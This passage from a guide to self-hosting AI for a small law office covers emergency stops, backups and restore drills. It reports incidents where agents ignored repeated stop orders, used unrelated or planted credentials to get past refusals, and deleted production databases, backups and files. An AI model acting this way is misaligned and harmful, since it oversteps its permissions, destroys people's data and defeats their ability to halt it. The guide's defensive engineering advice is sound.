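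Neglect would be easier to measure. Anyone can look up the version number of an open Ollama server, so a company like Censys could count how many servers still ran a version older than 0.17.1 in each week after 25 February. If the number barely fell until May and then dropped quickly, that would be good evidence that the missing security notice kept people from updating. A steady decline from February would suggest that most owners update on their own schedule and seldom read the notes.

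## Stopping a system and restoring it: emergency stops, backups and drills

If an agent begins deleting client files, the law office doesn't have time to think, as it usually would after a bad update. It needs a way to stop the agent within seconds and a copy of the files kept where the agent can't reach it.

### Five steps, from the model to the power cable

An emergency stop is a short, written list of tested steps. Later steps generally stop more of the system, and most take more work to reverse.

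| Step | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the inference server | New answers, so the model can't choose another action | Commands the agent has already started |
| 2. Stop the agent and every program it started | Its commands on that machine | Jobs it scheduled for later or started on other computers |
| 3. Cancel its access tokens and passwords | Its use of the mail account and other services, from any computer | Anything that needs no login, such as deleting files on the server's own drive |
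| 4. Unplug the network cable | All traffic in and out, including an intruder's commands | Programs already running on the server |
| 5. Cut the power | Everything on the machine | Jobs on other computers, and any use of data that has already left |

The first step alone is often not enough. If the agent has written a script that deletes 50 files a second, the script can delete 10,000 files in 200 seconds without further output from the model.

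The order in the table suits an agent that has made a mistake. If an intruder has root access, the office should unplug the network cable first, because an intruder who notices programs stopping can restart them or begin destroying evidence. The intruder may already have copied the credentials, so someone should then cancel them from a different computer.

Cutting the power also erases the memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program and the addresses it was connected to. Once the network cable is unplugged, the contractor can copy the memory to an external drive, which takes about 11 minutes for 128 gigabytes at 200 megabytes a second. The copy will contain recent prompts and the disk's data key, so it needs to be encrypted too.

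Cutting the power locks an encrypted disk if the server needs a typed passphrase or PIN to start again. If a TPM unlocks the disk automatically, an intruder's program may start up with everything else when the power comes back. A simple rule for the office is to pull the power plug if files are disappearing from the server. If something looks wrong but nothing is being destroyed, it's better to pull the network cable and call the contractor.

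### A stop order sent to the agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until instructed. This had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox, but the real one was so large that the agent had to shorten its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait.

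Willison reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from a phone what the agent was doing. Yue then told it to stop three times, once a minute, while it kept issuing commands to clear old mail. Yue then ran to the computer, a Mac mini, and the deletions ended only after Yue killed all the processes on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026).

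A lost instruction is a fairly common cause of such accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 28 of them an instruction had dropped out of the agent's record in this way.

Yue's orders failed because a chat message is just more text for the model to interpret. The agent program may not pass it on until the current task ends, and the model may not obey it. A stop button on the server is better, but an intruder with root access can disable it. The office therefore needs at least one way to stop the agent that depends on neither the agent nor its machine. The simplest is a cable that anyone in the office can pull without asking permission.

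At night nobody is there to disconnect the server by hand. A partner could use a phone to log in to the mail provider and cancel the agent's access, or switch off the server through a remote-controlled socket on a separate network. An attacker who took over the socket could shut the server down but couldn't read anything on it, so the socket adds little risk. Tokens that expire after 15 minutes also help. If a separate computer has to renew them, switching off that computer ends the agent's access within 15 minutes.

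The office can test all this with a harmless task. The contractor tells the agent to create one empty file every second and one draft in a practice mailbox every minute, and a lawyer then follows the written instructions to stop it. New files and drafts should stop appearing within a minute. The contractor should also try the cancelled token, because some services keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires.

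### Nine seconds at PocketOS

No emergency stop would have helped PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test system. The agent looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

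Crane's most recent other backup was three months old. PocketOS restored it and started rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while rental customers arrived to collect cars that the system no longer showed as reserved. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

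Crane blamed Railway for giving every token full permissions and for keeping backups on the same volume as the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that customers could create narrower tokens, but admitted that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

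The two accidents call for different remedies. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents by what went wrong between people and AI systems. It separates cases in which nobody had a real chance to intervene, such as the nine-second deletion, from cases in which somebody tried and failed, such as Yue's. A better stop button would help only in the second kind. For the first, the office needs limits in place before the agent starts.

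### Brakes that act earlier

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin describes several such limits besides the human check on messages to other people. He thinks it reasonable to let an agent connected to a cryptocurrency wallet spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. A hijacked agent could then steal $3,000 in a month if nobody noticed, but it couldn't empty the wallet overnight. He would also limit the number of payments and the data attached to them, because an agent could leak secrets through a series of tiny transfers.

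Buterin wants risky actions to require agreement from both the human and the model. People get distracted or tricked, and models make other kinds of mistakes, so one may catch a harmful action that the other misses. If a lawyer misses one harmful action in ten, the model misses one in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in fifty. The real rate is probably higher, because a convincing forgery may fool both. The human can override the model, but only after a delay or extra effort.

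Buterin's own test shows a weakness in this plan. When Buterin asked the model to send a scam email, it refused the first time but only warned him to reconsider the second time. A refusal has to block the action to count as a vote. The office should also get that vote from a separate model that sees only the proposed action, because a hidden instruction that took over the agent would also control its vote.

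Human approval protects less than it seems to when the reviewer can't see what a command will do. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code destroyed the live database of an online course platform in February 2026 while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was supervising it. According to his detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published as alexeyondata, the agent was cleaning up duplicate resources on Amazon's cloud. It proposed using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a stored list of what exists. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. But the agent had replaced the current list with an old one that included the live platform.

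More approval requests might not have helped, since Zhong and colleagues describe users who tire of them and approve everything. Their alternative is a file system called YoloFS, which sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them and shows what each command has altered. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still awaiting the user's decision, so the original files were intact. The agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, as many as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less often.

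A law office could apply the same idea without new software by having the agent move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. A program running under a separate account would empty the folder after 30 days. This can't work for email, so the office still needs a person to approve messages to new recipients.

Approval is most useful for actions that nobody can reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades 536 agent tools on a draft five-level scale of how reversible their actions are. The grade differed from the tool's own label for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. The grades are also provisional, since a reviewer's ratings matched them in only 75 of 148 cases. The contractor should therefore test whether an action can be undone on a practice file before letting the agent perform it unsupervised.

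Narrow permissions also reduce the damage, but an agent may look for a way around them. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested small open-weight models, of the kind a self-hoster might run, on nine database systems. They planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. Qwen3.5-9B found it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them, mostly after the database refused a request. Other models used it less often or never. An office that restricts its agent should therefore also search the agent's files for stray passwords and tokens, like the one PocketOS's agent found.

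### Copies that the agent can't reach

The usual advice for backups is the 3-2-1 rule, which is to keep three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy in another place. For the law office, these could be the server's own drive, a backup computer in the locked cupboard and an external disk at a partner's home. The office would then still have two copies if a drive failed, and the copy at the partner's home if a fire destroyed the other two.

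PocketOS's backups broke the rule because they were on the same volume as the database. Kaya and colleagues found that a backup stored beside the original is easy to lose even when the original survives. In 215 of the 392 trials in which protected data was lost, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. One task was to remove everything not on a list, and the copy wasn't on the list.

A backup stored far from the original is still at risk if the agent or an intruder can log in to where it is kept. A copy on a disconnected disk is safe from both. The office could keep two external disks and swap them every Friday, so that one is always disconnected. That disk will be up to a week out of date, but a nightly copy on the backup computer will have most of the newer changes.

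An unalterable copy is kept on storage that blocks anyone, including the account's owner, from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Several cloud companies rent out such storage. The office can encrypt its files before uploading them so that the cloud company can't read them. But the office can't delete a client's file early either, so it should choose a short period, perhaps 90 days.

If the server sends its files to the backup computer with a password that allows deletion, an intruder on the server can use that password to erase the backups. Having the backup computer fetch the files avoids this, because the server then doesn't need the password.

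Old versions matter as much as separate copies. Suppose an agent corrupts part of the document index and nobody notices for 40 days. If the office keeps only the last 30 nightly backups, every one of them contains the damage. By keeping seven daily, five weekly and twelve monthly versions, the office can go back a year with 24 versions instead of 365. Most backup programs store only what changed between versions, so these take far less space than 24 full copies.

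File-syncing services usually copy a deletion to every synced device, but many also keep deleted files for a while. This helped William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes when asked to renumber pages, but that Dropbox still had the files.

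An AI agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of the television contest *The Challenge* weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Because the backup system had failed, the producers lost months of work and had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

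Outcomes like this are common among the accidents that people report. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the victim recovered, 31% of cases were easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from a backup. In the other 40%, some or all of the data was permanently lost. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a file they quickly restored.

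### What to save

| Item | What to back up | If the office has no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Their hashes, and one copy in case the download site removes them | It can usually download them again |
| Weights trained on the office's cases | The full file or add-on, and the training data | It has to repeat the training |
| Client documents | Every original, with old versions | They are gone |
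| Document index | The database and its access rules | It can rebuild the searches from the originals, but must set the access rules again |
| Chat history | All of it, for as long as the office means to keep it | It is gone |
| Settings | Program versions, standing instructions, firewall rules and tool permissions | Somebody has to remember them |

The disk and backup encryption keys should be stored apart from the backups, ideally split between several people. Agent credentials are better left out of the backups, because the office should issue new ones after an accident or an intrusion.

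Restoring a database can recover the right data but leave an intruder's access in place. Kaya and colleagues scripted 22 typical mistakes and tried to undo them with the minimum backup that each database's makers recommend. The backups undid every loss of protected records. But on two of the four systems tested, MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore. After an intrusion, the contractor should therefore rebuild the server on an empty drive instead of copying files back onto the old system.

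### How long a restore takes

An internet connection of 100 megabits a second carries 12.5 megabytes a second, because a byte is eight bits. The shortest possible transfer time is the size of the data divided by this speed.

| Data | Internet, 100 megabits a second | Local disk, 200 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40-gigabyte model | 53 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 2 terabytes of files, index and history | 44 hours | 2 hours 47 minutes |

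An office whose only surviving backup is online would therefore need almost two days for the download alone. Using a disk would be about ten times as fast, even if fetching it from a partner's home across town took an hour. Uploading is often slower than downloading. At 20 megabits a second, the first online backup of 2 terabytes would take more than nine days, and the office couldn't fully restore its data from that backup until the upload finished.

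The office can shorten the wait by restoring the most urgent files first. If the files for active matters take up 20 gigabytes, they will arrive in 27 minutes over the same connection, and the lawyers can work from them while the older files are restored. The office can restore the model later, since the lawyers can read a contract due that afternoon without it.

These times don't include finding a new machine. If a fire destroys the server, a replacement with a suitable graphics card may take days to arrive. An ordinary laptop can hold the documents in the meantime, and could run a smaller model.

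The office also has to decide how much recent work it is willing to lose. If it backs up at 2 a.m. and the server fails at 11 p.m., it loses 21 hours of changes, including any letter written that morning. Backing up the case files every hour limits the loss to an hour of changes and takes very little time or storage if only a few files have changed.

### A drill on a blank machine

A backup program's success report shows only that it wrote some data. Somebody has to rebuild the system from that data to find out whether the office can use it. Grigorev had nightly backups but had never fully tested restoring them, and discovered only after the accident that Amazon had deleted them along with the database.

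The contractor probably knows how to rebuild the server from memory, so someone else should lead the drill, using only the written instructions. The law office's drill could go as follows.

1. Start a clock, and take a computer with an empty drive. Keep it off the office network, so that a restored agent can't send real letters.
2. Collect the backup key from the people who hold its parts.
3. Fetch the offsite disk. Leave the original server and the nearest backup alone, as if a fire had destroyed both.
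4. Install the operating system and the recorded version of the inference server, or a later one if that version has a known flaw.
5. Copy the model and compare its hash with the recorded one.
6. Restore the documents, index, chat history and settings.
7. Check the result against the criteria below, and test the emergency stop on the rebuilt system.
8. Stop the clock, correct the instructions and erase the test machine.

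| Check | Pass |
|---|---|
| Time | The active matters are readable within four hours and everything within one working day |
| Age | The newest document is no more than a week old, the longest gap between disk swaps |
| Completeness | 100 documents chosen at random open and match their recorded hashes |
| Model | It gives acceptable answers on 20 old contracts with known answers |
| Access | The paralegal's account can't search a matter closed to the paralegal |
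| Old credentials | The rebuilt agent can't sign in to the real mail account |
| Instructions | Nobody had to call the contractor |

If all 100 documents match, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of its files are damaged. A check of this size is enough to find a backup that has been failing for months, but could easily miss one damaged folder. A program can compare every hash overnight if the office wants more certainty.

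A drill once a year, and another after any major change, is a reasonable amount of work for five people. Part of the drill can be automated. After the accident, Grigorev set up a system that restores the course platform's latest backup to a new database every night. Creating the database takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a query then counts the entries in one table. This check would quickly reveal a missing or unreadable backup, but not that half the entries were wrong or that nobody could find the password.

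### What a provider can restore, and what it can withhold

A provider normally keeps several copies of its customers' data, often in more than one building, so customers lose no data if a disk breaks or one room burns. In the PocketOS and Grigorev accidents, the hosting company also had a copy that neither the customer nor the agent could see. Amazon took 24 hours to restore Grigorev's database, and to get a quick reply, Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to the monthly bill. If a self-hosted server in a storeroom burns, no hosting company has a hidden copy of its data.

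Copies that protect against broken hardware may not protect against a valid command to delete or overwrite data. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux, a Railway customer on a cheap plan, reported that an agent had overwritten a live database while installing LiteLLM. The plan didn't include backups, and an automated reply said that Railway doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions". Railway did restore PocketOS's data, but after a public outcry, so customers shouldn't assume they can use a provider's own disaster copies.

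Large operators with professional staff also neglect backups. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 public systems. It destroyed G-Drive, an online storage service for civil servants, and about 858 terabytes of their files. G-Drive had no outside backup, and officials said it was too large for one. Its size was a poor excuse, because a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy 858 terabytes in about eight days, and later backups would only need to include changes.

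A provider can also lock a customer out of intact data by suspending its account over an unpaid bill, a suspected breach of terms or a government order. If an office keeps its documents, chat history and backups all in that account, it loses access to everything until the dispute ends. An office that uses a hosted model should regularly export its chats and settings to a disk it owns. A self-hosting office has the same problem if its only offsite backup is in rented storage.

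After a hardware failure, a provider is more likely than most small offices to have a working copy. Self-hosting gives an office more control over old versions and who can delete them, but only if someone makes and tests the backups.

### Drill results that would settle the comparison

The best evidence would come from surprise drills in randomly chosen offices. Researchers would arrive with a blank machine, declare the server and everything else in the building lost, and record whether the office restored its active files within a working day. If 59 offices all succeeded, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such offices would fail. Offices that agree to take part would probably do better than average, so the researchers should also report how many refused.

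Providers would need to take the same test. An auditor could delete practice accounts without warning, some by having an agent issue a valid command and others by simulating the loss of a data centre, and time how long each provider took to restore them. The auditor should report results for the cheapest plan separately, since a five-person office is likely to buy that one.

A second study could test whether practice closes the gap. Researchers would help half of a group of self-hosting offices carry out one drill, leave the other half alone, and test everyone a year later. If 75% of the first half and 50% of the second could restore their systems, 58 offices in each half would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the offices that had practised did as well as the providers, the remaining difference would be that self-hosters have to buy a few disks and do one day's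 work a year. If most of them still failed, a small office would have good reason to leave its only copy of anything important with somebody else.
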